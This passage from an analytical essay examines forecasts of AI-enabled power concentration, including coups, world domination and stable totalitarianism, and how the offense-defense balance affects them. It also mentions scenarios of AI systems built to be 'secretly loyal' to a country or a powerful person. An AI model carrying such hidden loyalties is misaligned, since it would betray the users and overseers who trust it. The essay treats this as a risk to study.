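| **Persuasion:** effects fade and rival channels compete | Lowers it | Lowers it slightly, though a few officials may be enough | Lowers it, unless the ruler controls every channel |
| **Domestic:** surveillance outpaces private communication | Little direct effect | Lowers it for outsiders, raises it for those who run the surveillance | Raises it greatly |

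Like strong defenses in the second row of the model, the battlefield and nuclear assumptions make conquest rarer and rule longer-lasting. Someone who becomes more confident that nuclear submarines will stay hidden should think it less likely that one state will rule the world, but more likely that today's nuclear-armed dictatorships will last. An estimate of "power concentration" that combines the two could therefore rise or fall.

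### Why separate probabilities mislead

Multiplying separate estimates for each domain is valid only if the domains are independent. Suppose an attacker must get past a rival's nuclear forces, its automated army and its civilian infrastructure, and has a 10% chance with each. If the three were independent, the attacker would get past all of them 0.1% of the time.

A breakthrough in hacking could help an attacker overcome all three barriers, because nuclear command, military robots and power grids all depend on computers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a breakthrough. With it, the attacker has a 70% chance of overcoming each barrier, and without it about 3.3%. The overall chance for each barrier is still 10%, but the chance of overcoming all three rises to 3.4%, or 34 times the earlier figure.

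Automation is likely to strengthen this connection. Davidson notes in the interview that nobody can hack a human mind, so hacking will matter more to military power as armies and governments automate their work. An estimate that is reasonable for an army of human soldiers could be far too low once robots replace them.

On Davidson's account, a small group seizing power would also make dominance by one state more likely. He told AXRP that the United States would probably not dominate the rest of the world completely if it avoided a coup. Many groups share power there, some of them committed to trade and friendly to other countries, and competition between American companies would keep the price of AI low abroad. A dictator could force those companies to charge foreigners extortionate prices, and fewer people could restrain him.

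Concentrated power can also make it easier to gain more power. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Davidson describes how a country far ahead in AI might cause coups elsewhere by selling systems secretly loyal to it or giving a chosen foreign politician exclusive access to its best AI. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that seizing a government or a leading company makes it easier to grow rich and control what people hear, which in turn makes it easier to seize more power.

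A lead in AI that looked decisive would give rivals more reason to unite against the leader or sabotage its data centers, so the leader's chance of gaining control might not rise steadily with the size of its lead.

### Published estimates

There are few published estimates of AI-enabled power concentration, and none of those described here includes a separate number for the offense-defense balance. The most direct is Davidson's guess of a 10% chance of a coup in the United States over the next 30 years, compared with about 2% if political trends continued without AI. Spread evenly, these risks come to about 0.35% and 0.07% a year.

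Davidson explained on AXRP roughly how he arrived at 10%. He thought some conditions were fairly likely, such as very few companies having superintelligent AI. He put the chance that a powerful person would do something as extreme as building secret loyalty into an AI, before others had put checks in place, at about 40%, and the chance that it would work at about 40% too. Multiplying them gives 16%, which he treated as close enough to 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a head of state are two separate routes. If each route had a 16% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 29%. If the same conditions made both possible, it could be as low as 16%.

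The offense-defense balance is implicit in the step about whether a coup would work. Someone who thought automated armies were easy to hack might give that step a probability of 80% instead of 40%, which would double the final estimate. Davidson clearly expects hacking to become more important, but he does not say how much of his 40% depends on it.

The estimate also covers only the United States. Davidson considers the danger greater in China and Russia, whose leaders already have most of the power they would need. He describes a future in which the United States stays democratic while China's leader uses AI to make his rule permanent. The 10% excludes that outcome, which would be more likely if strong defenses stopped either country from overthrowing the other's government.

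80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* estimates a less than 1% chance that, over roughly the next century, a totalitarian regime will emerge, dominate at least a large part of the world and entrench itself so that it lasts for many thousands of years or forever. It gives a ruler who has the necessary technology and tries to entrench himself only a 5% chance of success, partly because the rest of the world would probably resist.

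That 5% combines two routes to totalitarianism, which strong defenses would affect in opposite ways. Strong defenses would help other countries resist a conqueror, but would also help a regime that had already taken over a great power and wanted only to keep it. The article suggests that the second route may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future. Because the 5% isn't broken down by route, a reader cannot tell whether stronger defenses should raise or lower it.

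*David Althaus's Shortform* gives the article's figure as about a 1 in 30,000 chance that a regime controls the world indefinitely. Althaus thinks a totalitarian regime is considerably more likely to control "a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future", though he says he has not thought about it much. Part of the gap arises because a regime could control a fraction of the world without conquering the rest. Althaus also suggests there may be disagreement about the argument that other countries have strong reasons to work against such a regime. That disagreement would partly concern the offense-defense balance, because countries that want to resist must also be able to.

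In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. In the two-state model, concentrated power lasts a thousand years 61% of the time if r is 0.05% a year, and practically never if r is 5%. Caplan's estimate therefore depends mostly on what could remove such a government. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so the balance between the ruler and the population would matter most.

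The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people who were about to attend a summit on threats to humanity's survival. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The survey did not include a separate estimate of concentrated power, and it is unclear whether rule by a few people would count as disempowerment. One respondent took disempowerment to mean a future with few or no human values left, and a human dictatorship might not fit that definition.

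In the same survey, 43 of the 59 guests wanted more work on takeovers by people using AI. One commenter objected that the organizers had partly chosen guests who shared their outlook and had recommended memos promoting this topic. An organizer replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. A guest who thought such takeovers unlikely could still want more work on them if few people were studying them.

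MacAskill is clearer about the balance than any of these forecasters. He thinks even a small lead in AI could soon become decisive, and he counts lasting defense dominance as a separate route to permanent power. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the value of possible futures to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is not an estimate of concentrated power, because good institutions that became permanent would also reduce the variance.

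Forecasters who publish only a total probability can agree on it while disagreeing about most of the estimates behind it. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of lasting control at 4% and the chance of a large lead at 40%. Ana thinks conquest is easy but rule is short, so she puts the chance that the leader conquers its rivals at 50% and the chance that its rule then lasts at 20%. Ben thinks conquest is hard but rule is long, so he reverses those two numbers.

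Suppose a new technology makes territory so easy to defend that a lead is half as likely to bring control, but any control gained will last. Ana's estimate of the chance of lasting control rises from 4% to 10%, while Ben's stays at 4%. If they wanted only to prevent lasting control, Ana should oppose the technology and Ben should be indifferent to it. Readers could predict this difference if Ana and Ben had published their estimates for all three steps, but not from the shared 4% alone.
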